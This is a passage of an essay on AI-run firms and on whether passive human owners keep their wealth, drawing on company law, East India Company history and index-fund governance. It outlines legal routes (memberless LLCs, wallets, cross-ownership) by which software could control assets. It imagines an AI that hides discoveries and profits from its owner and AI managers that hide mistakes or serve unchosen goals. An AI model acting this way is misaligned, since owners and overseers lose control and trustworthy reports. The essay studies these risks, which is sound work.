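In 2014 the law professor Shawn Bayern proposed a route that needs no new law. It uses a limited liability company (LLC), whose owners can arrange most of its affairs in a contract called an operating agreement. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, sets out the steps:

1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The person adopts an operating agreement that binds the LLC to do whatever a certain program decides.
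3. The person withdraws from the LLC.

If this works, the LLC still owns its property and can sign contracts, but it has no human member and a program makes every decision. The program legally owns nothing, but no person has a right to the profits, so in practice the firm is AI-owned.

An ordinary corporation wouldn't work, because US states require its directors to be human. A partnership probably wouldn't either, since it has always meant an association of two or more people.

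Some LLC statutes leave more room for a firm without owners. Under the Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model law that states can adopt, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. An operating agreement can't change some of the act's grounds for dissolution, such as a court order for fraud or illegality. The 90-day rule isn't one of these, so a founder could apparently write an agreement that removes it. New York's statute gives an LLC 180 days "or such other period as is provided in the operating agreement", so a founder might try to specify a much longer period, such as a thousand years.

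This argument relies heavily on what legislators left out. They were most likely thinking of a sole owner who dies, leaving heirs who need a few months to take over. Fagan himself thinks a company without people is more likely to survive as an LLC than as a partnership, but he writes that such entities are probably illegal and their status after 90 days is uncertain.

Even if a court accepted the argument, the LLC could easily end. A judge could dissolve it for breaking the law, or the state could cancel it for failing to file reports or pay fees. If the program crashed, no member could replace it. Legislators could also close the gap with one sentence, and Delaware's draft already contains such a sentence for AICs.

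Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, accepted Bayern's argument and found it alarming. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), he warned that companies controlled solely by software would do best in crime and terrorism, because there would be no human to arrest. He thought governments would struggle to stop these companies because officials often don't know who controls the companies they register. A company can also move its registration to another state or country, and places that earn fees from registrations have a reason to be lenient. This supports one premise of the competition argument, that countries that forbid AI systems from owning firms lose ground to countries that allow it.

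The lawyer Matthew Scherer replied that courts would not read a statute about ordinary businesses as giving software the powers of a legal person. He is probably right about any case that reaches a judge. But a judge can reject that reading only if somebody sues and discovers that the company has no people in it, and a company that pays its bills and files its forms may never go to court.

### The orphan and the elk

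Fagan imagines an AI system that leaves its owner, whereas Bayern's founder leaves on purpose. A company called Parent, Inc. builds Orphan AI to search patents for missing links between existing inventions, and tells it to generate profit. Orphan AI finds several valuable links and keeps them secret. It sets up Orphan, Inc. to sell medical diagnostic software that depends on them. The software makes a lot of money, and Parent knows nothing about it.

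Under present law, Orphan AI could not form a corporation because it has no human directors. Fagan supposes that the law has changed and asks who would own Orphan, Inc. He proposes applying accession, an old rule that the owner of a thing also owns what it produces, such as a cow's calf or the interest on savings. Under this rule, Orphan, Inc. and all its profits would belong to Parent.

Fagan admits that the comparison is loose. A calf needs its mother, whereas Orphan, Inc. can operate without Parent, and the philosopher David Hume thought that being separate and independent could help determine who owns what. Fagan settles the matter on economic grounds, arguing that Parent would spend less on building Orphan AI if it expected to lose whatever the AI discovered.

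Sometimes nobody can trace an AI system to its owner, who may have lost track of it or hidden the connection to avoid tax. If the system sits on a firm's private server, Fagan would give it to that firm. If it runs on rented cloud computers, he would give it to whoever first breaks its encryption and takes control, just as a wild elk belongs to the hunter who catches it. Where capture costs more than the system is worth, a government or charity could offer a bounty. If breaking in costs $50,000 and the system would earn its captor only $30,000, a bounty of more than $20,000 would make it worth breaking in. Fagan sees no point in making the government the automatic owner, since it would have title to something it couldn't control.

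If the rule worked, AI systems could run away without reducing the human share of wealth for long, because every stray asset would go to a person or to a company that people own. But an AI system, unlike an elk, can copy itself, so someone who captured one copy of Orphan AI might find that another had already moved the money. Breaking into cloud accounts is also a crime, as Fagan notes, and if it became legal, thieves could claim that other people's systems had looked abandoned.

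The rule also does little to help owners who have kept their title but lost control. Nobody disputes that the teachers' pension fund owns 40% of Marlow, so a court has no ownership to reassign. The teachers instead need a way to make Marlow follow their instructions.

### Control without title

An AI system may not need legal title to assets if it can control them another way. The simplest way is a cryptocurrency wallet, which is essentially a secret key that lets anyone who knows it spend the money. Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, notes that software can create a key without showing identity documents. The software could then earn cryptocurrency and use it to rent the computers it runs on. Xu wants AI systems to become economic peers of humans in this way. But a land registry won't record a secret key as the owner of a factory, and whoever owns the computers can still turn them off.

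A foundation has a purpose and a board but no shareholders, so its founder could use the charter to instruct the board to follow an AI system's advice. In a purpose trust, a trustee holds property for a stated aim, such as keeping a program running, rather than for any person's benefit. Courts in many countries refuse to enforce such trusts unless the aim is charitable, but some offshore jurisdictions allow them.

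Firms can also own one another. Suppose Marlow and a haulage firm each own 90% of the other, and people own the remaining 10% of each. Each firm earns 100 a year and pays out everything it receives, including what it gets from the other:

payout of each firm = 100 + 0.9 × payout of the other = 1,000

Each firm's payout is ten times its earnings because the firms repeatedly pay the same money to each other. People receive 10% of each firm's payout of 1,000, or 200 in all, which is everything the two firms earned. But if votes are proportional to shares, people have only a tenth of the votes and can't make either firm pay out anything. If the firms owned each other completely, no profit would reach people.

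Company law limits firms' ability to control themselves by owning one another. In Delaware, a corporation's shares carry no votes while a subsidiary it controls holds them. If such subsidiaries held 90% of the shares and people held 10%, the people would decide every vote. If the firms owned one another entirely, nobody could vote, and a court could appoint a custodian to run them. An LLC might avoid the voting rule through its operating agreement.

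| Arrangement | What it still needs | How easily a state could cut it off |
|---|---|---|
| LLC without members | A bank account, yearly filings and a court that accepts it | Easily, once somebody notices |
| Wallet run by software | Other people's computers, and an exchange if it wants ordinary money | Hard to seize the coins, easier to order exchanges and hosting firms to refuse service |
| Foundation | Board members and a bank | Easily, by replacing the board |
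| Purpose trust | A trustee, a bank and usually someone with the right to sue the trustee | Easily at home, slowly if the trustee is abroad |
| Firms that own one another | Human directors if they are corporations, and banks | Fairly easily, after tracing who owns what |

All of these are more trouble than paying a person to own the firm and do nothing. An AI-run firm could offer somebody $500 a month to be its only member and sign whatever it sends. None of the four state bans prevents this, because the owner is human. But the owner would keep legal powers over the firm. Under Delaware's draft, for example, the member of an AIC could withdraw the company's spare cash, or close the company and keep whatever was left after paying its debts. The arrangement would therefore last only as long as the owner was content with the monthly payment.

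## Did shareholders control the chartered trading companies?

An owner's legal powers are useful only if the owner can find out what the firm is doing and make it obey. The shareholders of the Dutch and English East India Companies often could do neither. Each company had a state charter that gave it a monopoly on its country's trade with Asia. The shareholders lived in Europe, while the people spending their money in Asia knew far more about the business, acted long before anyone at home could object, and commanded soldiers.

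### Isaac Le Maire's complaint

Before 1602, Dutch merchants financed voyages to Asia one at a time. When the ships came home, the managers sold the cargo, presented accounts and shared out the profits, and investors who disliked the result could stay out of the next voyage. Those who joined every Amsterdam expedition earned an average of 27% a year, according to *An Admiralty for Asia* (Gelderblom, de Jong and Jonker, 2010).

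The Estates General, the Dutch Republic's highest political body, wanted to carry its war against Spain into Asia, so it pressed the rival firms to merge into the Dutch East India Company, or VOC. Of the 46 articles in its charter, 22 dealt with the directors and only six with the shareholders. The charter named the first 76 directors, who held office for life, and let provincial and city governments choose later ones from lists the company drew up. Shareholders had no vote. They had to leave their money in the company for ten years and had no right to see full accounts until 1612.

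VOC shareholders had a right to a dividend whenever the company's available cash reached 5% of its capital, but the directors ignored it while the company spent heavily on forts and soldiers. In 1605 investors who had kept their money in a separate 1602 expedition began to receive large payments, while VOC shareholders got nothing. The VOC's shares fell from 140% of their face value in 1605 to 80% in 1606.

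Isaac Le Maire, a big shareholder, had left the board in 1605. In 1609 he sent a long complaint to Johan van Oldenbarnevelt, the Republic's most senior official. He wrote that rising debts were consuming the profits, that the directors took no advice, and that they were enriching themselves while trying to avoid publishing accounts. He also tried to pressure the directors by selling shares for later delivery to drive down the share price. The government responded by banning people from selling shares they didn't own.

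The directors feared that investors who saw the accounts would withdraw their money, so they asked the Estates General to waive the duty to present them. It resisted at first, and even asked for some shareholders to attend board meetings, but gave way in November 1613. Investors who had signed up for ten years now had their money in the company permanently. By 1612 the directors had paid out 162.5% of the capital, equal to the original investment plus ten years' interest at 6.25%. Gelderblom and colleagues suspect that the directors chose this sum so that they could say they owed the shareholders nothing more.

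Shareholders could still sell, but the buyer then had the same problem, so selling let one person out without giving shareholders as a group more power. Selling could also be expensive. Someone who paid the 1605 price of 4,200 guilders for shares with a face value of 3,000 could get only 2,400 for them a year later. A low share price worries directors who need to attract new investors, but the VOC's directors could borrow, and from 1609 they had a state subsidy.

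People at the time knew how to give shareholders more power. A 1606 draft charter for a West India Company would have let shareholders elect the directors, with a third standing for re-election every two years, and let the largest shareholders audit the accounts. Later drafts dropped these clauses because the government wanted to keep its hold over the companies. The VOC is therefore weak evidence that managers can escape everybody's control, since its directors were free of shareholder control largely because they answered to the state.

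### Half a year from London

English shareholders had much more formal power. Before 1773, anyone with £500 of stock could vote in the General Court, the shareholders' assembly and the company's highest authority (Bowen, 1991, *The 'Little Parliament'*). But the directors they elected couldn't control the company's employees.

Erikson and Bearman (2006) estimate in *Malfeasance and the Foundations for Global Trade* that employees in Asia were six to eight months away from any central authority. If a captain disobeyed orders, the directors might take years to find out and punish him. Most of the directors' information about Asian markets came from the employees they were trying to check.

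By 1680 the company had stopped trading between Asian ports and left that business to individuals. It let ships' officers fill part of the hold with their own goods on those routes, which gave captains a reason to stay in Asia long after the company wanted them home. The company leased its ships and had to pay their owners for delays, which probably cost it up to 36% of a season's profits. Oaths and money bonds didn't stop captains from overstaying, and the company couldn't easily choose more obedient ones because the shipowners sold the captaincies.

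The captains' disobedience also helped the company. Erikson and Bearman used the records of 4,572 voyages to map which ports English ships connected. In the 1720s the *Princess Amelia* visited Mokha on the Red Sea, Bombay, Batavia (now Jakarta) and Amoy in China, among other ports. Captains seeking private profit linked markets that had little to do with one another, which gave the company better information about prices and more suppliers. The Dutch kept tighter control through a headquarters at Batavia, where officials protected their existing income and failed to pursue direct trade with China.

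The sociologist Emily Erikson, in *Between Monopoly and Free Trade*, attributes much of the English company's success to its policy of letting employees trade for themselves. But shareholders were also lucky that what the captains built for themselves was useful to the company. In the earlier article, she and Bearman show that the directors regarded the captains' long detours as cheating and tried for about a century to stop them.

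The company eventually regained control of its ships. After 1760 more of them went to fewer ports, and in the 1780s the company reformed the sale of captaincies. This gives some support to the ownership argument, which depends on owners being able to take charge again after a long lapse. But the directors regained control only after the conquest of Bengal had made the company far richer and more powerful.

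### Shareholders in a government

In 1757 the company's army defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey. In 1765 the company, which had been a buyer of cloth and pepper, took over the province's finances and with them the taxation of millions of people. In a standard account that Erikson and Bearman summarise, employees dodging local taxes on their private trade drew the company into Indian politics, and it could not get out.

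The historian Philip Stern disagrees that the East India Company became a government by accident. His book on its early history, *The Company-State*, describes a body that collected taxes, made war and founded colonies. According to Reviews in History, Stern argues that the company had government-like authority over its employees and property from the start. Inkstick's *The Company and the State, Part I*, citing research by Swati Srivastava, reports that it gained the right to raise soldiers and make war or peace in 1661, and sovereignty over Bombay in 1669. If Stern is right, by 1757 shareholders had owned part of a small government for decades, which its employees then made larger.

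Many shareholders welcomed the conquest because they expected Bengal's taxes to pay for higher dividends, and they campaigned for an increase. Rival groups fought over the company's elections. A rich shareholder could "split" £10,000 of stock among 20 friends and so control 20 votes. Shareholders could also use the assembly to hold directors to account. In 1771 and 1772 a group of directors speculated improperly in the company's stock, and a few well-informed shareholders exposed them by asking detailed questions. The scandal ruined the chairman, Sir George Colebrooke.

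Questions asked in London had much less effect in Bengal. Employees there could send money home by paying it into the company's local treasury in return for a bill of exchange, which the company had to pay in London. In 1768 and 1769 the directors limited how many bills Bengal could issue. But Bengal's tax revenue was disappointing, its military and civil costs kept rising, and its officials issued bills far beyond the limits.

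By July 1771, huge numbers of bills were reaching London. The directors could have refused to pay, but two committees warned that this might badly damage the company's credit and recommended paying. *The East India Company crisis of 1772* (Bowen, 2009) reports that the bills the company was liable for rose from £296,562 in one year to £1,577,959 in the next. The directors had given clear orders and had every legal right to do so, but by the time they learned that their employees had disobeyed, they had to either pay the bills or risk the company's credit.

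### The company loses India and keeps its dividend

In 1772 the company fell into a financial crisis and the government had to step in. Lord North, the prime minister, told Parliament that the Crown would govern the company's territory better than "Directors incapable of governing it", as UK Parliament's *Parliament and the East India Company* records. Over the next century Parliament took away the company's powers one by one. Nogues-Marco (2021), in *Measuring Colonial Extraction*, describes the main acts:

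| Act | What happened to control | What happened to shareholders' income |
|---|---|---|
| 1773 | Parliament regulated how the company was run | Parliament capped dividends |
| 1784 | A government board took charge of Indian government and revenue | Dividends continued |
| 1813 | The company lost its monopoly of trade with India | Parliament renewed the cap |
| 1833 | The company stopped trading and governed India on the Crown's behalf | Indian revenue paid the dividends, ahead of other charges |
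| 1858 | The Crown took over the government of India | Indian revenue went on paying them |
| 1873 | Parliament arranged to wind up the company, which it did in 1874 | The government bought out the shareholders |

The 1833 act made the shareholders close to rentiers. The company had mixed its trading debts with the debts it ran up as a government, and Thomas Macaulay, then a member of Parliament, thought separating them would be too difficult politically. Parliament charged all the debts to India. Shareholders were no longer liable for the company's debts and no longer had a claim to its profits beyond a dividend that Parliament had guaranteed.

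The English company's shareholders therefore kept receiving income for 90 years after the government board took command in 1784, and for 16 years after the company stopped governing, even though they no longer made its main decisions. This doesn't fit the assumption in Critch's story about the production web that owners who lose control eventually lose everything. It also doesn't fit the ownership argument, in which dividends are often treated as evidence that firms still serve their owners.

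### Who paid for the dividends

The East India Company's largest source of revenue was a tax on Indian land, which by several estimates took around half of what the land produced. Nearly 70% of the company's spending in India went on the army, and about 3% on roads, irrigation and other civilian public works. A famine in 1769 and 1770 killed about three in ten of Bengal's 10 million people, and the company kept pursuing its land revenue.

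India also paid for goods that Britain had already consumed. The company used Indian tax money and debt to buy Indian goods for sale in London. Parliament later transferred the debt to the Indian public. Nogues-Marco estimates that by 1858 it equalled 13% of India's annual output, and she regards it as exports that India was never paid for.

Historians disagree about how much this harmed India's growth. Morris D. Morris argued in 1963 that low productivity and political instability had held India back, and that British rule probably stimulated its economy. Tirthankar Roy puts more weight on a lasting excess of labour relative to land and capital, and considers the drain of wealth to Britain hard to define or measure. Nogues-Marco's accounts show that Indians were paying, under laws they had no say in, but they can't establish how India would have developed under other rulers.

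The shareholders' income was safe because a strong government chose to protect it and could make people with no vote pay for it. But some governments have taken other owners' property without compensation.

### What AI managers would lack

The owners of an AI-run firm could get information much faster than the shareholders of 1771. Marlow's teachers, for example, could get the accounts from its AI manager in seconds. But a delay matters more when the manager works faster. A captain might visit a handful of ports in the six months that a letter took to arrive. An AI manager that made 1,000 decisions a minute would make about ten million between two weekly board meetings. If some of those were contracts, the teachers might have to choose, as the directors did in 1771, between accepting commitments they had forbidden and ruining the firm's credit by refusing.

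Most of the company's employees hoped to go home rich. This made them cheat, but it also gave London some hold over them, because they relied on the company's bills to send their fortunes home and on British courts to protect those fortunes once they got there. They also could not stay in charge for long, because between 15% and 20% of the company's seafarers died in a typical sailing season, and survivors retired. An AI manager would not have to retire, and it may have no home within reach of its owners' courts.

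An AI manager that did not want a private fortune would have no reason to smuggle. But if it pursued some other goal that its owners hadn't chosen, they could not win its loyalty with a share of the cargo space, as the company tried to do with its captains. Replacing it might not help if the replacement was a copy of the same model.

Most importantly, both companies answered to a state that was stronger than they were. Parliament could cap the English company's dividends, take over its territory and decide who would pay its debts. A government can still do this to an AI-run firm, since it can close the firm's bank accounts or send police to its factory. This would be much harder if the government depended on AI-run firms for weapons, tax collection and administration. Even a strong government might protect only the owners' income and keep control for itself, as Parliament did.

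## What do index funds show about inattentive owners?

Isaac Le Maire tried to control the directors of the Dutch East India Company, but most shareholders today don't try to control theirs. In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means counted 44% of the 200 largest American companies outside finance as having so many small shareholders that none of them could overrule the managers.

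Small shareholders have good reason not to pay attention. Suppose Marlow's owners sell the firm to 100,000 savers in equal shares. One saver spends a weekend with the accounts and finds waste that costs the firm $1 million a year. Even if the managers agree to stop it, the saver gains only $10 a year.

### How owners get paid without watching

Shareholders elect a company's directors, who can dismiss the chief executive. Badly run companies also attract takeovers. If poor management has cut Marlow's value to $300 million, and better managers could raise it to $400 million, a rival can buy the company from the savers for $340 million, replace the managers and gain $60 million. The savers together gain $40 million just by accepting the offer.

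Many companies pay executives partly in shares, so executives lose money when shareholders do. The law also requires directors to take reasonable care and to put the company's interests before their own. A single shareholder can sue directors who break these duties, often through a lawyer who gets paid only if the case succeeds, and all the other shareholders benefit.

These protections often fail. Courts rarely overrule a business decision just because it turned out badly. In *Index Funds and the Future of Corporate Governance*, the law professors Bebchuk and Hirst (2019) explain that takeovers have also become harder, partly because Delaware's courts let boards obstruct them.

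Some of the protections would also work less well against an AI manager. Paying it in shares wouldn't motivate it if it didn't want wealth, and any lawsuit would have to target the human directors who were supposed to supervise it. Shareholders could still vote to replace it or sell their shares to a bidder.

### A fund that buys everything

An index fund holds the shares on a published list, such as the S&P 500 list of large US companies, usually in proportion to each company's market value. If Marlow made up 0.1% of the list's total value, the fund would keep 0.1% of its money in Marlow. Nobody at the fund has to decide whether batteries are a good business, which makes the fund cheap to run. Vanguard's fund for the whole US stock market charges 0.04% a year, or $4 on savings of $10,000 (Hu, Bishop and Partnoy, *Mirror Voting*, 2026).

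The fund owns the Marlow shares and the saver owns part of the fund, so the saver normally has no vote at Marlow. A small team at the company that manages the fund votes instead. Three such companies, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, dominate the index fund business.

Estimates of the Big Three's holdings differ. Goswami (2025), in *Activist investors are losing the Big Three*, puts them at roughly 20% of the US stock market. A January 2026 post on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance gives 15% to 16% of the S&P 500 and says the three are the top shareholders in over 75% of its companies. Their share of the votes is larger than their share of the stock because many small shareholders never vote. If the three hold 20% of a company and the owners of only 80% of its shares vote, they cast 25% of the votes. Bebchuk and Hirst found about the same share for S&P 500 companies,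 using 2017 data.

Hu and colleagues regard this as the reverse of the problem Berle and Means described in 1932, when owners were too scattered to check managers. A few offices now have enough votes to check them, but the people in those offices vote other people's shares.

### Ten thousand dollars' worth of attention

Bebchuk and Hirst explain why the fund managers have little reason to use those votes well. In their example, a fund holds $1 billion of a company's shares, and closer oversight would raise the value of that holding by 0.1%, or $1 million. The savers would want the fund's manager to spend up to $1 million on it. But if the manager charges 0.1% a year, it receives only an extra $1,000 a year. With future income discounted at 10% a year, that is worth:

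$1,000 ÷ 0.10 = $10,000

The manager therefore has no financial reason to spend more than $10,000, which is 1% of what the savers would want. Better oversight wouldn't win it customers either, because rival funds that track the same index would gain just as much without paying for it.

The three companies spend very little time and money on each holding. Bebchuk and Hirst estimate that, for each $1 billion holding, BlackRock spends less than four days of staff time and $5,000 a year, and Vanguard and State Street each spend less than two days and $2,500, according to Harvard Magazine's *Index funds defer to corporate management* (2020).

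Bebchuk and Hirst also think the fund managers defer too much to the companies whose shares they hold. Those companies may be their customers, and a fund manager that kept forcing out chief executives would make powerful enemies who could lobby for new restrictions on it. The voting records are consistent with this. Goswami reports that in 2025 Vanguard supported only 8.6% of the candidates whom activist investors put forward for company boards, State Street 11% and BlackRock 14%. But these figures don't measure the quality of the candidates, and other shareholders also tend to side with management. Resolutions proposed by management won average support of 95.6% that year, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *US Proxy-Voting Trends* (2026).

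The fund managers say they take oversight seriously. BlackRock's chief executive, Larry Fink, said in 2018 that the company would double its oversight team within three years. Two other law professors, Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock, argue that index fund managers have better incentives than most shareholders, because even a tiny fee on an enormous holding adds up. Bebchuk and Hirst accept that the incentive can be significant but say it is far too small. These views are compatible, because a fund manager with $10,000 at stake will pay more attention than a saver with $10, but much less than someone who owned the whole $1 billion.

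### About a dozen people

John Coates, a Harvard law professor, worries more about power than neglect. He warned in 2018 that a dozen or fewer people would soon control most public companies, which he called the "problem of twelve". He has since put it more cautiously, telling Harvard Law Today that around a dozen people who run the biggest index funds and private equity funds have "strong influence" over every US public company.

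BlackRock argued in a 2019 analysis that it had less power than critics thought. In a large majority of shareholder votes, the winning margin was bigger than any single index fund manager's stake. Bebchuk and Hirst reply that companies pay close attention to such large shareholders anyway.

When index fund managers have overruled a board, an active investor has sometimes led the challenge. In 2021 a hedge fund that owned a tiny fraction of the oil company Exxon got some of its candidates onto the board by persuading the three biggest index fund managers to support them, as Harvard Law School recounts. The index funds had the votes, but the hedge fund had to find the problem, choose the candidates and run the campaign.

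The three companies have since begun to break up their voting power. Each has been splitting its voting team into two groups with separate policies, according to an August 2025 post on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. Each also lets some investors choose among several voting policies. At Vanguard, 507,000 people with $151.3 billion had joined by the end of July 2026, up from 82,000 people with $9 billion a year earlier (Almazora, 2026, *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients*).

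By Vanguard's figures, nearly 22 million people with nearly $4 trillion are eligible to choose how their shares vote. About 2% of them have joined, with about 4% of the money, and the rest have left the choice to somebody else. Among those who joined, investors with 38% of the participating money chose to follow the recommendations of each company's board, and investors with 28% chose Vanguard's policy.

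### Voting by software

Savers can already invest without anyone making a judgment about a particular company. Some funds buy shares by formula, such as those that are cheapest relative to profits. Robo-advisers are online services where savers enter their age, goals and tolerance for losses. Software picks a mix of funds, often index funds, and adjusts it as prices change.

Funds rely heavily on proxy advisers, firms that recommend how to vote at shareholder meetings. Some funds follow these recommendations almost without exception, which critics call "robovoting". In the speech *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting*, Daly (2026), an official at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), traces the advisers' influence to a 1988 letter from the Department of Labor. Over the following decades, fund managers came to believe they should vote on everything, and proxy advisers offered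 a cheap way to do it.

AI is now taking over some of this work. In January 2026, Reuters' *JPMorgan’s asset management arm to end use of proxy advisers in US* (2026) reported on an internal memo announcing the change. The advisers' replacement is an AI-powered platform called Proxy IQ, which analyses data from more than 3,000 annual meetings and makes recommendations to portfolio managers, according to *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape* (Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues, 2026). *Jamie Dimon’s bombshell on proxy advisory delivers a body blow* (Torrenzano, 2026) says JPMorgan will rely "solely" on the platform. That is probably an overstatement, since portfolio managers still receive the recommendations and can presumably reject them. Glass Lewis, one of the two main proxy advisers, is also moving towards AI. *Glass Lewis and Clarity AI merge, with Madrid as their AI centre* (Dina, 2026)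 reports on its merger with an AI company in September.

Fund managers may also stop deciding how to vote. In December 2026 the SEC's *Supplement to Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers* confirmed that they need not vote if their clients agree. They can also use mirror voting, in which a fund splits its votes in the same proportions as the other shareholders. If 60% of the other votes favour a merger, so do 60% of the fund's. Hu and colleagues recalculated past votes and found that mirroring would have changed less than half a percent of the outcomes.

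But those other shareholders included investors who had studied the proposals. If index funds held 90% of a company and mirrored everyone else's votes, the owners of the remaining 10% would decide every outcome.

### Why somebody has to do the research

Inattentive owners have done well so far. Shares in large US companies have returned an average of about 10% a year before inflation since the 1920s. Index funds, which ordinary savers have been able to buy since 1976, have passed on nearly all of the market's return to millions of people who have never read an annual report. This is good evidence for the ownership argument because it shows people can live on a firm's profits without understanding or supervising it.

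But these savers depend on other people's research. The economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz explained in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) why not everyone can be passive. If share prices reflected everything anyone could find out, research would earn nothing, so nobody would pay for it and prices would stop reflecting new information. Prices must therefore stay inaccurate enough to make research worth its cost.

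For example, suppose that analysts can earn a total of $1 million a year by finding mistakes in share prices, and that each analyst costs $50,000 a year. Ten analysts would bring in $100,000 each, so more would join, while forty would bring in only $25,000 each, so some would quit. The number settles at 20, when each analyst brings in just enough to cover the cost. In Grossman and Stiglitz's full model, extra research also makes the mistakes smaller.

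Accurate share prices also help hold managers accountable. A bidder notices Marlow because its shares look cheap compared with what the company could earn. If nobody did the research, Marlow's share price might stay high under bad managers, who would then profit from their own shares.

### If AI does the research

AI could make research much cheaper. If an analyst cost $500 a year instead of $50,000, $1 million would pay for 2,000 analysts instead of 20. In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, cheaper research makes prices more accurate, which would help savers who do no research.

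Clever AI traders wouldn't necessarily take much from index funds. If the whole market gains 8%, someone who holds all of it also gains 8% before fees, so the other investors must average 8% too. AI traders who make 15% do so at the expense of other active investors. Index funds can lose a little when they have to trade, such as when a company joins the index. The bigger problem, which Millidge raised, is that no fund can buy into firms that never sell shares.

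Cheaper research might also reduce the neglect that Bebchuk and Hirst describe. If AI could do $1 million worth of oversight for $10,000, the fund manager in their example would have a reason to pay for it, but would still have reasons not to offend the companies it oversees.

These benefits depend on AI analysts reporting what they find to the people they work for. If the same model manages Marlow, prepares its accounts and advises funds on how to vote, it may miss the same mistakes in each role, or help to hide them. A different model or a human auditor might catch them, but only if somebody cares enough to hire one.

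Mirror voting would become riskier if AI systems owned the actively managed shares. Suppose people own 90% of Marlow through index funds that copy the other shareholders' votes, and AI-owned funds hold the remaining 10%. People would receive 90% of any dividend, but the AI-owned funds would choose the directors. If those funds also owned all of Marlow's chip supplier, they could gain by making Marlow overpay it by $10 million for chips. They would lose $1 million on their Marlow shares and gain $10 million through the supplier, while the index fund investors would lose $9 million. Shareholders can sue over deals like this, but only if someone notices that the chips were overpriced.

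## Has passive wealth lasted without work or political power?

Index fund investors ignore the companies they own, but most of them work or once worked, and nearly all can vote. People in a decoupled economy might have only their property. Historical cases give some idea of how long people in that position keep it, though it is easy to pick only cases where the owners lost their property or only cases where they kept it. The table sorts some well-known cases by whether the owners had political power and whether others needed something from them.

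| Owners | Political power? | Did others need them? | What they kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| English monasteries, 1536–1540 | Some | Not much, in the king's view | Pensions for most monks |
| Oxford and Cambridge colleges | Some, at court | Yes, to train clergy and officials | Most of their endowments |
| Japanese samurai, 1876 | Very little as a class | Some of them, for skills and money | 25% to 98% of their stipends |
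| Native American landowners, 1887–1934 | Very little | Hardly, though others wanted the land | About a third of the land |
| Irish landlords, from 1903 | Yes | Only to sell | More income at first, much less later |
| French bondholders, from 1914 | Yes, as voters | Yes, for loans | A fifth of the gold value by 1928 |
| French holders of Russian bonds, 1918 | None in Russia | Not immediately | About 1% |
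| Retired people today | Yes | For votes and savings | Most of their pensions so far |

These owners lost their property in different ways. Russia's new rulers confiscated it and paid nothing. The Irish landlords sold theirs for a good price. The French bondholders kept their bonds, but inflation eroded the bonds' value.

### The samurai become bondholders

The samurai, Japan's hereditary warriors, made up about 5% of the population and lived on stipends. After the revolution of 1868, the new government took over these payments, which cost between a quarter and a third of its budget. By 1869 it had cut the stipends of samurai on the losing side almost to subsistence, as Sakeda and Akita recount in *The Samurai Disestablished*. In 1873 it offered poorer samurai six years' income, half in cash and half in bonds, to give up their stipends for good. Nearly 95,000 samurai accepted such an exchange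 over the next three years.

In 1876 the government forced everyone else to exchange their stipends for bonds. Basco and Tang (2023), in *The Samurai Bond*, give the scale, from which we can work out how much income a samurai kept:

share of income kept = years of stipend paid in bonds × interest rate

The poorest stipend holders received bonds worth 14 years' stipend at 7% interest, so their yearly interest equalled 98% of their old stipend. Someone with a stipend of 6,000 yen a year received bonds worth seven years' stipend at 5%, which yielded 35% of the old income. The very richest kept 25%. The government had already cut many stipends before 1876, so the full loss was often larger.

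Some samurai rebelled, but their last big revolt failed in 1877. Yamada (2021), in *Making reform and stability compatible with each other*, argues that the new rulers had divided them. Samurai with money or administrative skill found positions in government, schools, banks and business, though not in the army. The others lost income and couldn't rebel effectively without the ablest samurai to lead them.

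Abei Iwane, a samurai whose domain had been on the losing side, spent 1874 demanding that local officials let him give up his stipend. He thought that anyone who took unearned income for a day robbed somebody else of a day's labour. Rentiers can't assume that everyone, or even every other rentier, will think their income is fair.

But the government did pay the bonds, and redeemed the last of them by 1906. Inflation hurt the holders in the first few years, and some sold at a discount. The new national banks could use the bonds as capital, and Basco and Tang report that the number of these banks rose from 6 to 153 in three years. A default would therefore have hit the banking system as well as the samurai, which may be one reason the bonds proved safer than the stipends.

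### Landlords who sold at a good price

Irish landlords had far more power than the samurai, including seats in the British Parliament, but their tenants were organised. Rent strikes began in 1879, and courts set up under an 1881 act cut rents by about 21% on average, according to Ask About Ireland's *The Land League Crisis*.

Parliament eventually paid the landlords to sell their land. Under the *Irish Land Act 1903*, the state lent tenants the money to buy their farms, and they repaid it over about 68 years. The act guaranteed approval for loans that left tenants paying 10% to 30% less than a recently fixed rent, or 20% to 40% less than an older one. Landlords got 20 to 24 times their yearly net rents, plus a 12% government bonus, according to Irish Farmers Journal's *Where have all the landlords gone*. They were paid in cash, whereas earlier acts had paid them in government stock, according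 to *The sale of the Leinster estate* (2013). More than 5,000 of the remaining 7,000 landlords had sold by 1914.

*From landlord to rentier* (Mc Carthy, 2017) traces the money from four estates. All four families were better off at first. The Duke of Leinster's family had received £20,943 a year in net rents. Its investments then brought in £23,720 a year, and it no longer had to deal with tenants.

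The Leinster money lost buying power because most of it went into mortgages and later bonds, which paid a fixed sum while the cost of living doubled between 1905 and 1922. When the duke died in 1922, death duties took £108,846, about a sixth of the portfolio. Ten years later the British government offered holders of its 5% war bonds a choice between their money back and new bonds at 3.5%. Most took the new bonds, which paid 30% less.

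In Mc Carthy's model, the family tries to keep up the purchasing power of its 1922 income and runs out of capital by 1978. The model leaves out changes in investment prices, so it illustrates what inflation can do rather than recording the family's actual finances.

He contrasts the Leinsters with the heirs of the American oil investor William Rockefeller, who left $50 million in 1922, mostly in company shares. By 1937 the heirs had drawn $9.5 million, yet the estate had grown by almost $14 million. Neither family had to work, but the Rockefellers owned part of growing businesses. This is encouraging for Marlow's teachers, who hold shares through their pension fund, as long as Marlow keeps paying them, but less so for anyone whose pension is a fixed number of dollars.

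Because the landlords had taken cash, they were not exposed when the Irish government stopped passing their former tenants' repayments on to Britain in 1932. Britain eventually settled for £10 million and, Mc Carthy estimates, wrote off almost £115 million. Even a powerful state recovered less than a tenth of what it was owed once the debtors had their own government.

### Inflation in France, default in Russia

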